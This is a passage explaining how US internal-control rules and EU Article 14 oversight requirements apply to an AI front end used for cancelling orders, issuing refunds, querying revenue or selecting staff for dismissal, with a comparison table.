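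These laws cover a front end to the extent that it can affect the accounts, though they do not mention language models or prescribe an approval screen. Even a read-only tool matters if someone copies its revenue figure into a quarterly report. Cancelling an order before any shipment or payment usually changes little in the accounts. If the customer has paid part of the price, the company may owe a refund, which the accounts have to show.

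| Use of the front end | EU Article 14 | US internal-control rules |
|---|---|---|
| A private wholesaler cancels orders | No | No |
| A US-listed wholesaler pays refunds | No | Yes |
| A US-listed company queries revenue for its accounts | No | Yes |
| A private employer in the EU uses a system designed to select staff for dismissal | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
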